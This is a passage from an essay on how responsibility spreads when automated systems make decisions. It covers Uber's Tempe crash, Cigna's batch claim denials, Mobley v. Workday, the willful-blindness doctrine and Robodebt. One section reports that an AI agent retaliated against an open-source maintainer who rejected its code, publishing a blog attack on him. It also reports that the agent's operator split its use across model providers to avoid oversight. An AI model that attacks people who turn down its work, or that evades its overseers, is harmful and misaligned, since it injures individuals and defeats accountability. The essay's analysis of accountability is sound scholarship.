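Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They expected the driver to deal with real emergencies, but the car sounded no alert until a fifth of a second before impact.

Other decisions had left the driver as almost the only safeguard. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo found its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, which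 let it run more cars. Uber's software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to expect this.

Uber also knew that drivers used their phones. In the year before the crash, it had caught 18 of them by checking footage from cameras inside the cars, then fired nine and retrained the rest. But it checked infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage.

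Vasquez is nevertheless a poor example of a blameless operator. Company policy banned phone use, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. She had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island and made worse use of it. The argument for calling her a moral crumple zone is that so little of the blame went to anyone else.

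Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could be charged. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a short letter that gave no detailed reasons (Polk, 2019). She sent the driver's case back and recommended that an expert analyze the crash video, which she thought probably misrepresented what could be seen that night.

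Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*. The company accepted a financial cost, but only the driver was convicted of a crime.

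The NTSB divided the causes similarly, naming the driver's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" and listing Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight. Visual Expert, a site that comments on accident investigations, objects that this conclusion ignores the board's own findings about the company. But the board's chairman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not made safety its top priority. By regulation, the NTSB does not assign blame, though a reader could easily take "probable cause" to mean the main culprit.

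Prosecutors may have had ordinary reasons for treating Uber and the driver differently. Uber's failings came from several decisions by different people, each with a technical or commercial justification, and a crime usually requires a person with a guilty state of mind. The driver's failing belonged to one person, and the company's own camera had filmed it, but nobody had filmed the discussion that led Uber to put only one employee in each car.

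### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

A safety driver who stays alert can sometimes do the job, but someone assigned to nominal review cannot, however alert they are.

In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described such an arrangement at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, called PxDx, checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna considered the procedure acceptable. Claims that did not match went to one of the company's doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said.

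According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in that time, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

The signature made it profitable to reject small claims. A conventional review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Cigna estimated in a presentation that this would lead to 17,800 more denials and save about $2.4 million a year, and acknowledged that patients might pay more themselves. It added the test. Cigna estimated in another document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so it could expect to hear about few of its mistakes.

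Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had built PxDx to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happened after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care. Alan Muney, the former executive who created the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, but said that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

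Muney could be right about most of the claims. The documents do not show how many denials were wrong, and a simple matching rule might make few mistakes. But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot catch the rule's mistakes. One patient, himself a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. Cigna upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency could hardly have been documented without a test. An independent reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test.

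Cigna's doctors have not become moral crumple zones so far. Reporters named some of them, but the patients sued the company. Their signatures seem to have served mainly to make an automatic decision look like the medical judgment the law required. A former official who helped conceive the system said his team thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone" and that the company's lawyers approved it. The arrangement was thus deliberate, but the evidence suggests its purpose was to save money and that deniability was at most a useful by-product.

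The patients' case, filed in California in July 2023, remains undecided. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and noted that the judge had dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for benefits and several others. He let some plaintiffs pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in the interests of the plan's members. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs planned to ask in October for permission to represent a wider class of patients, and the court had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

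### Whether oversight rules help

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. His first objection is that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad recommendations and also override good ones.

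Green's more troubling objection is that the rules legitimize flawed systems. A public agency that could not defend an algorithm on its merits can answer critics by promising that a person will check every decision, without making the algorithm any better. When the algorithm later fails, attention shifts from the officials who bought it to the person who was supposed to catch the error, so the safeguard itself creates the moral crumple zone. Green would require agencies to show in advance that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public could then review and reject the plan.

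One reply is that this counts against bad oversight, and that a rule can require better oversight. The EU AI Act, for example, requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. Uber's changes after the Tempe crash suggest what better oversight might involve. The company put a second employee back in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, let Volvo's emergency braking stay on, and tested at no more than 25 mph. Most of these changes either helped the driver pay attention or made safety depend less on the driver's attention.

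A stronger reply is that even a poorly followed review requirement gives victims something to enforce. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let part of the case continue because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. If Cigna had openly let software decide, the patients might have had a weaker claim. But Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade before reporters obtained its documents, and during that time the requirement mostly made the denials look respectable. A review rule needs someone to check whether the reviews happen, which is close to what Green proposes.

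### When people believe the computer

The UK Post Office scandal shows how far blame can move down an organization when its leaders trust a computer's records over a person's word. Horizon, introduced in 1999, was ordinary accounting software built by Fujitsu. It sometimes showed false shortfalls in the accounts of local branches. The subpostmasters who ran these branches were contractually responsible for losses, and many paid from their own savings. More than 900 were convicted of offenses such as theft and false accounting, most in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

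The subpostmasters could not inspect Horizon, the software that produced the evidence against them. The Post Office and Fujitsu had much better access to it, but English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute. The subpostmasters were the people closest to the error, and their contract already made them liable for shortfalls. No one had been given the job of correcting Horizon's output, so this was not a case of failed oversight.

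### Who observers blame in experiments

Accident histories can make the pattern look more regular than it is, because researchers pick memorable cases. Experiments can vary who made the mistake while keeping everything else the same. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine.

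When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that erred. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. People therefore don't always blame the human, but a human error seems to reduce the blame they place on a machine that also failed. Both made mistakes in Tempe, as in most accidents where a supervisor fails to catch a machine's error. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore put too little pressure on carmakers to fix their software.

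These participants' judgments could be defended, since a human who fails to intervene may deserve more blame than a machine. The judgments reported in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), by Niek Beckers and colleagues, are harder to defend. Participants recognized that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver and less on the vehicle and its manufacturer. This result is the closest of these to Elish's claim, because participants gave little weight to a limitation they understood.

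In contrast, Peng Liu and Yong Du found in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022) that people judged automation more harshly than a human for comparable crashes. The conflicting findings suggest that the result depends on how researchers describe the accident and what each party did wrong. A company therefore can't safely assume that the public will always blame its operator.

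Courts may instead ask whether a professional met the expected standard of care. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues put this question to more than 1,300 US adults acting as mock jurors. Each read about a patient who had sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had spotted the problem.

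In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. This rose to about 73% when the AI had found the bleed but the radiologist had missed it. When the AI had missed it too, the figure was about 50%, and chance could explain the difference from 56%. The lung-cancer case followed the same pattern. Participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

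These results give a reviewer a reason to agree with the machine. A radiologist who overrules a correct AI looks worse to jurors than one who had no AI, but one who goes along with a mistaken AI does not. If the nurse in the insurance example reasons the same way, she will approve the agent's denials even when she has doubts, and her review will become less of a real check. The jurors judged only the radiologist, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have preferred to blame the hospital or the software's developer.

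Real jurors can divide the blame. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had taken his eyes off the road to look for a dropped phone. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. About $200 million of that was punitive damages, so the jury wanted to punish Tesla even though it found the driver mostly at fault.

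## How responsibility is spread across teams, vendors and contracts

The Miami jury only had to divide blame between one driver and one carmaker. A company that uses an AI agent often relies on several suppliers, each of which divides its work among teams. The more people share a decision, the less each one needs to know or control, and the harder it is to blame any one of them for the result.

### Four contributors to one denied claim

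In the insurance example, a vendor supplies the model and the insurer does everything else. A real insurer might also hire an integrator, a firm that connects the model to the claims system and decides which records the agent sees. Suppose the insurer covers an expensive drug only after a cheaper one has failed. A patient who tried the cheaper drug three years ago without success files a claim, the agent proposes a denial, and the nurse approves it.

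| Contributor | What they know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The model tends to treat a missing record as proof that nothing happened | The model |
| Integrator | The agent receives only the last two years of records, which keeps costs down | Which records the agent receives |
| Insurer's managers | The policy requires proof that the cheaper drug failed | The policy, the savings goal and the choice of suppliers |
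| Nurse | The agent's summary mentions no earlier treatment | This denial, if she has time to look further |

None of the contributors knows enough to predict the denial, but the first three facts together make it likely for every patient whose cheaper drug failed more than two years ago. Each contributor could have prevented it with one change that they saw no reason to make.

This is the problem of many hands in an AI supply chain. Sometimes one person was clearly at fault but outsiders cannot identify them, which better documentation would solve. In other cases, as here, the documentation might show only a series of small, defensible choices. The integrator was careless to leave out old records if it knew about the drug policy, but otherwise it was just saving money.

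The insurer is still the only party that deals with all the others. Before launch, it could have run a few hundred old, correctly paid claims through the agent and seen which ones the agent denied. So the insurer's ignorance is easier to criticize than the vendor's, even though the vendor knows more about the model.

Suppliers may think someone else is responsible for their part. An engineer interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined a developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component." AI agents can lengthen the chain of responsibility by starting sub-agents, which may start more. Nguyen and colleagues call this "recursive diffusion" and point out that the chain can grow faster than anyone can trace it.

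### Accountability sinks and agency laundering

The patient now calls the insurer. The person who answers can read out the decision but cannot change it or pass the complaint to the managers who set the policy. Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), calls this an accountability sink, in which a rule or system absorbs the complaint and no person has to answer for the decision. The sink also keeps the managers from learning that the system is making mistakes.

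The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham described a different wrong, agency laundering, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). A person launders their agency when they are responsible for an outcome but hand part of the work to a technology and let it obscure their responsibility, so that others do not demand an explanation. An executive who set the 8% savings goal would be doing this if they told reporters that an objective system had decided each claim on the medical evidence.

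An accountability sink blocks complaints, while agency laundering hides who was responsible for the decision. A sink can exist without any deception, for example because a company cut its call-center budget. Laundering can happen even where complaints work well, since the insurer might reverse every denial that a patient appeals while its executives still present the savings goal as the software's medical judgment.

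The remedies differ too. If a member of staff could reverse denials, the sink would be gone, but the public would learn nothing about the goal. Publishing the goal would make laundering harder, but the patient would still be talking to someone who could not help her.

### How contracts move the risk

Companies often agree in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the law professor Charlotte Tschider (2024) argues that such agreements distance AI makers from the harm their systems cause and make victims less likely to recover money.

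A disclaimer of implied warranties removes promises that would otherwise apply to many sales under US law, such as the promise that a product is fit for ordinary use. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, however large the loss. An indemnity obliges one party to cover the other's losses from certain claims, so a vendor indemnified by its customer could lose a lawsuit and have the customer pay.

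Suppose the vendor charges the insurer $3 million a year and their contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If wrongful denials cost the insurer $40 million, the insurer can recover at most $3 million from the vendor, even if a fault in the model caused every wrongful denial. The vendor might still fix the model to keep its customers, but it has much less to lose than the insurer.

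The cap is defensible, because the vendor cannot watch how every customer uses its model and the insurer may have accepted the cap in return for a lower price. It becomes a problem when one party bears the loss and the other keeps the information needed to prevent it. If the contract makes the insurer responsible for checking the agent's output but gives it no right to test the model or see its error rates, the insurer is in much the same position as its own nurse, although it could have bargained for better terms and she could not.

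The patient never agreed to this contract, so the cap would not ordinarily limit her claim. She would still have to show which company caused the denial, without access to the model or the tests. Consumers who use an AI product directly may be worse off. Tschider argues that companies now use contract terms to make consumers supervise AI they cannot understand. A company can then blame an injured user for failing to catch the error. In a minority of US states, a victim who was even partly at fault recovers nothing.

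The open-source agent software OpenClaw uses the MIT license, which disclaims all liability and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, grants rights that the developers cannot take back. The developers also have no central switch for turning off an agent that misbehaves. Disclaiming liability is easier to defend for free software than for a paid product, because volunteers who faced unlimited liability might publish nothing.

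### Mobley v. Workday

Since 2017, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday software. He says every one of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023, he sued Workday but not the employers.

Workday argued that US laws against job discrimination did not cover it because it only sold software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let part of the case continue. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) relied on the statutes' definition of an employer, which includes "any agent" of an employer. If employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be liable as their agent. The statutes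 did not distinguish between rejection by software and rejection by a person.

At the hearing, the judge asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built its tool to reject everyone who had attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, apparently nobody would be. The judge wrote, "This is the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address."

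She did not extend this to all software. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

The claims that depended on Workday's state of mind failed. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but that knowledge is not enough to show the intent to discriminate that the law requires. The judge also dismissed a claim that Workday had aided discrimination by employers, because Mobley had not described what any employer did wrong or how Workday knew of it. His claims of disparate impact survived. These concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Divided knowledge is a much weaker defense to such a claim, because the applicant does not have to prove what anyone knew.

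In ordinary agency law, the principal has some control over the agent, but employers cannot inspect Workday's algorithms or watch them work. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that Workday can still be their agent because a right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it. Employers can override a rejection, audit the results, switch features off or end the contract. An employer that says it had no control over the software may therefore have had control and not used it.

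The insurer's patients could not simply use Mobley's argument, because it depends on the words "any agent" in employment statutes. Job applicants have also lost some official help. Chang notes that an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The order did not change the statute that lets private plaintiffs like Mobley sue.

In May 2025, the judge allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. He had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

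Last June, the judge also let claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in employment go forward. Workday denied the allegations, saying that its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

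No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. The applicants have asked to turn the case into a full class action, and Workday opposed the request in a filing on November 10, 2026. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026).

### Who has the evidence

Mobley's lawyers still need data on who applied and whom the software rejected. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday's standard contract gives each customer ownership of its own content, and the judge found that Workday had no legal right to obtain that content on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the plaintiffs had also subpoenaed other companies, some of which replied that the plaintiffs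 should get the data from Workday.

The plaintiffs then argued that Workday possessed the data because it was on Workday's servers. In July, the court rejected this argument too. According to Strydom, the court found that Workday keeps the data in separate, password-protected accounts that its contracts do not let it access freely.

There are good reasons for such terms, since neither employers nor most applicants would want a software supplier browsing through job applications. But a contract that protects privacy can also leave a plaintiff going back and forth between the vendor and its customers for evidence. Nothing in these rulings suggests that Workday wrote the terms for that purpose. The plaintiff can still subpoena the employers, though collecting evidence from each one is slower and more expensive.

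The magistrate judge also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but the judge held that revealing the tests' existence did not waive the privilege. One argument for the privilege is that companies might test less if every result could be used against them in court. But it also lets a vendor advertise that it tests for bias without showing the results to the customers who rely on that claim.

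Workday did have to produce demographic reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

The case has also made employers' settings more important. Strydom explains that the age claim covers applicants only if the employer they applied to had turned on Workday's AI features. It excludes people screened solely on criteria the employer chose, because Workday's role is then no different from that of a spreadsheet maker. Later stages of the case will address whether employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms caused any disparity. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe as much of their product as possible as the customer's settings, and an employer that kept no record of its choices will struggle to dispute that description.

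CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate, before signing with a vendor, for access to their scoring data and any bias tests. This access would help an employer defend itself, but it would also make it harder for the employer to say it could not have known about any bias.

### An agent with no known operator

Unlike Mobley, the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh did not know which company to sue after an OpenClaw agent attacked him online. In February 2026, after he rejected a small performance improvement from the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, it replied with a link to its blog post about him (Willison, 2026). The agent had searched his earlier contributions for material and accused him of hypocrisy and selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

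The agent later posted an apology, then kept submitting code to other projects. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most of the people who took its side had come from discussions that linked directly to its blog, so they saw the agent's version of events first.

The operator came forward anonymously after more than a week, Shambaugh reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The operator called the agent a social experiment to test whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. They had switched among models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing, according to a copy of Shambaugh's post on Longterm Wiki. They did not explain why they had left the agent running for six days after the attack.

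In the insurance example, knowledge is divided because different companies do different jobs. Here, one operator divided it on purpose, perhaps only for privacy. As a result, no model provider could notice a pattern and step in.

By Bovens's definition, the operator became only partly accountable. They explained some of their conduct but chose which questions to answer, and nobody could impose formal consequences on them because they were anonymous.

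### Whether some arrangements defeat every effort

Nguyen and colleagues used this incident to illustrate their claim that some arrangements make accountability impossible "regardless of effort". They had first used their 15 papers and 27 interviews (13 technical, seven legal and seven on AI's social effects) to list 20 conditions that obstruct accountability, grouped into nine categories. They then turned each condition into a question and asked all 20 about OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis.

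| Category | The obstacle in plain terms | Conditions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Too many parties share the work, or some are too powerful to challenge | 4 of 4 |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue or punish the party that gets the blame | 3 of 3 |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or practitioners do not know them | 2 of 2 |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to a cause | 2 of 2 |
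| Moral incapacity | The system cannot understand or learn from blame | 1 of 1 |
| Temporal rationalization | Oversight is too slow, or decays as the system changes | 2 of 2 |
| Accountability displacement | Blame shifts to others, including the AI | 3 of 4 |
| Ideological rationalization | People present AI as impossible to govern | 0 of 1 |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Profit or speed comes before accountability | 0 of 1 |

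The questions are more useful as a checklist than as a score, because the total of 17 sounds worse than it is. At least three of the conditions hold for any AI system today, even a spam filter, because no AI system is a legal person, a natural person or able to understand punishment. The researchers acknowledge that they chose an extreme case, and they did not apply the questions to a second system, so we can't tell whether 17 is unusual.

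The "regardless of effort" claim is nearly true by definition. If a reform provides someone who can answer for the harm, Nguyen and colleagues say it has changed the arrangement, so no successful reform could prove them wrong.

They also place the conditions on a scale by how hard they are to fix. Existing measures can fix some, such as the lack of a named person responsible for an AI system inside a company. Others need new laws or different incentives. They consider accountability impossible in principle only at the far end, where the sole candidate for blame is an AI system that cannot experience punishment. Even there, they say, the law could make a human liable regardless of fault or restrict the use of such systems.

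That claim is much narrower than the phrase suggests, because it rules out little more than holding the AI itself to account. One of their own interviewees, a computer science professor, replied, "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog." You would sue the owner, and MJ Rathbun had the equivalent of one all along. Shambaugh did not know the operator's name. A rule that someone must be able to identify an agent's operator would have changed the case a great deal without making the AI easier to punish.

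The study's method also limits what it can show. The researchers found their papers by searching one database for variants of the word "unaccountable", which favors scholars who already see a problem. They conducted the interviews for a broader project, and one person coded all the transcripts, though the team reviewed the codes together. The interviews and papers can show what kinds of obstacles people describe, but learning whether efforts to remove those obstacles fail would require following organizations that tried.

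The interviews contained 20 passages about practitioners who did not know of, or did not use, the standards that applied to their work, while the 15 papers contained none. If this problem is common, it explains some of the gap that scholars attribute to opaque technology, and effort could fix that part.

The hardest case is an agent that has no owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They propose borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, even if the owner is hidden behind foreign shell companies. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or shut down its software.

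This would give victims something to sue, although the agent would deserve no more blame than a ship does. Unlike a ship, which is worth a lot of money, an agent might have nothing in its account. Unless the law also required agents to hold funds or insurance, an operator could keep a risky agent's account empty, hold the profits elsewhere, and leave victims to sue the agent.

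## Choosing not to know, and the law of willful blindness

The division of work explains much of the ignorance in an AI supply chain, but an organization can also stay ignorant by choice. The insurer in the earlier example could cheaply measure how often its agent denies valid claims. As long as it doesn't, its executives can truthfully say they know of no problem.

This ignorance can be valuable because many crimes and some civil claims require proof that the defendant knew a particular fact. Under US patent law, for example, a company that encourages others to infringe a patent is liable only if it knows that what they are doing is infringement, so ignorance is a complete defense. A company that sells a patented product without permission, however, infringes the patent even if it has never heard of it.

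Courts limit this defense through the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats a person who suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it as having known it.

### A drug courier and a deep fryer

In a bar in Tijuana, Mexico, a stranger called Ray asked a man named Jewell if he wanted to buy marijuana, then offered him $100 to drive a car across the US border. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. Jewell testified that he didn't know the drugs were there. Some evidence suggested that he was lying, and some suggested that he had noticed the compartment and avoided checking it so that he could deny responsibility if caught.

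In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the trial judge told the jury that it could convict an accused drug courier whether he knew about the drugs or had deliberately avoided finding out, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance and knowledge are "equally culpable", and that people ordinarily say they know things they aren't quite certain of. It also worried that if only certainty counted, drug traffickers would make sure their couriers never looked, and the couriers could then testify truthfully that they didn't know what they were carrying.

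Four judges dissented in an opinion by Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court. They pointed out that the jury could convict Jewell without finding that he thought drugs were likely. They gave the example of a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. He may also decide to take it home without finding out what is inside, but he is innocent unless he thinks it very likely contains drugs. The dissenters also wanted the judge to tell jurors to acquit Jewell if he actually believed there were no drugs in the car. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both safeguards and adds that a defendant who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish" did not act knowingly.

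The Supreme Court set out a general test for willful blindness in a dispute over deep fryers. In 1997, the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, and its chief executive knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to look for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring opinion.

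In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held 8–1 that willful blindness has two requirements. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". Pentalpha, a Global-Tech subsidiary, met both. It had copied SEB's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

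The Court wanted a stricter standard than recklessness or negligence. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person should have known of the risk but did not. The lower court had ruled against Pentalpha for "deliberate indifference" to a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because a known risk may be far from highly probable, and because a person can be indifferent without trying to avoid the truth.

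### Three versions of the insurer

Suppose a statute penalizes insurers that knowingly deny valid claims. In the first version of the example, nobody at the insurer thinks of measuring wrongful denials. The executives may be negligent, since a careful insurer would have checked. But they meet neither part of the test for willful blindness, because they do not believe that wrongful denials are likely and cannot deliberately avoid learning something that never occurred to them.

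In the second version, a staff doctor warns the executives that the agent seems to be denying valid claims, and they do nothing. If she described a few worrying files, the executives know of a risk and may be reckless to ignore it. If she attached a review in which 40 of 100 denials were wrong, they know about the wrongful denials, and a prosecutor does not need the willful blindness doctrine. Her warning could also fall between these cases, making wrongful denials seem very likely without proving them. Executives who merely leave such a warning unanswered meet the first part of the test but probably not the second, because they took no step to avoid learning more.

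The line between acting and failing to act is less clear than this suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court cited with apparent approval an appeals court decision that counted a defendant who "intentionally failed to investigate", and it gave great weight to what Pentalpha had not told its lawyer. So inaction may count if there is evidence that someone chose it to stay ignorant. An executive who replies, "Let's not look into this, because a court might read the answer," is in much more danger than one who is busy and forgets. Passive neglect often escapes the doctrine because it leaves little evidence of why nobody acted.

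In the third version, the insurer has been re-examining a hundred denials a month. The error count rises, the doctor warns that it will keep rising, and an executive orders the reviews to stop. If the executive believed that the agent was probably denying valid claims and stopped the reviews to avoid confirming it, the executive's conduct meets both parts of the test. The executive could still have a defense if, for example, the vendor had persuaded them that the reviewers were mistaken and the denials were sound, or if the insurer cut every department's budget that month. The timing of the order and any emails about it would matter a lot.

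The patients may suffer the same harm in all three versions, but under this test an insurer that never starts counting is safer than one that counts and then stops. The doctrine by itself therefore gives a cautious company little reason to start counting.

Liability also depends on what exactly the executives must know. If 10% of denials are wrong, they can be almost certain that the agent denies some valid claims while believing that any particular denial is probably correct. A statute against knowingly running such a practice could apply to them, while one against knowingly denying a particular patient's valid claim might not. The test is also harder to apply to a company than to one person, because one employee may have the suspicion and another may cancel the review.

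### Whether willful ignorance is as bad as knowledge

Kennedy dissented again in *Global-Tech*, 35 years after *Jewell*. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and he argued that judges should not stretch a statute to cover a different state of mind just because it seems equally bad. On this view, the doctrine punishes people for knowledge they lacked, and lawmakers who want to punish deliberate ignorance can write a law that does so.

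He also doubted that choosing not to know is always as bad as knowing. A lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court is plainly doing wrong. It is less obvious that a defense lawyer is just as culpable if they avoid learning whether their client's testimony is true. That may depend on why they stayed ignorant.

In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that willful ignorance is sometimes, but not always, as culpable as knowledge. He says people have a duty to inform themselves before doing something that may harm others. Someone who suspects harm, avoids finding out and goes ahead has both taken the risk and violated that duty. If the violation is serious enough, the two together can show as little concern for the victims as acting with knowledge would. If the violation is minor, or the person had a good reason not to ask, the law should not treat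 them as though they knew.

Sarch's argument gives a clearer answer for the insurer than for the defense lawyer. Checking a hundred denials a month costs the insurer little, patients cannot easily check for themselves, and avoiding embarrassment is a poor reason to stop checking. A defense lawyer's reluctance to ask is easier to justify, because defendants need someone they can speak to freely. Sarch's view can explain why an executive who stopped the reviews deserves as much punishment as one who knew, but it does not fully answer Kennedy's objection about the wording of statutes, because a statute that says "knowingly" may not allow that punishment.

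A court can sometimes avoid the problem because, as Kennedy noted, a person's attempts to avoid the truth can be evidence that they already knew it. An executive who cancels reviews just before they would have revealed a disaster may have had a good idea of what they would show.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an organization can leave an important question unanswered for years. The automated system sought to recover welfare payments from people who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person could not show it was wrong, the government demanded money back.

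Averaging income over the year fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while receiving benefits. Averaging gives them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they appear to have hidden income the whole time they were unemployed.

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for deciding whether it was lawful. In 2014, Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015, based on a proposal that didn't mention averaging or the legal problem. The government expected to save about A$1 billion.

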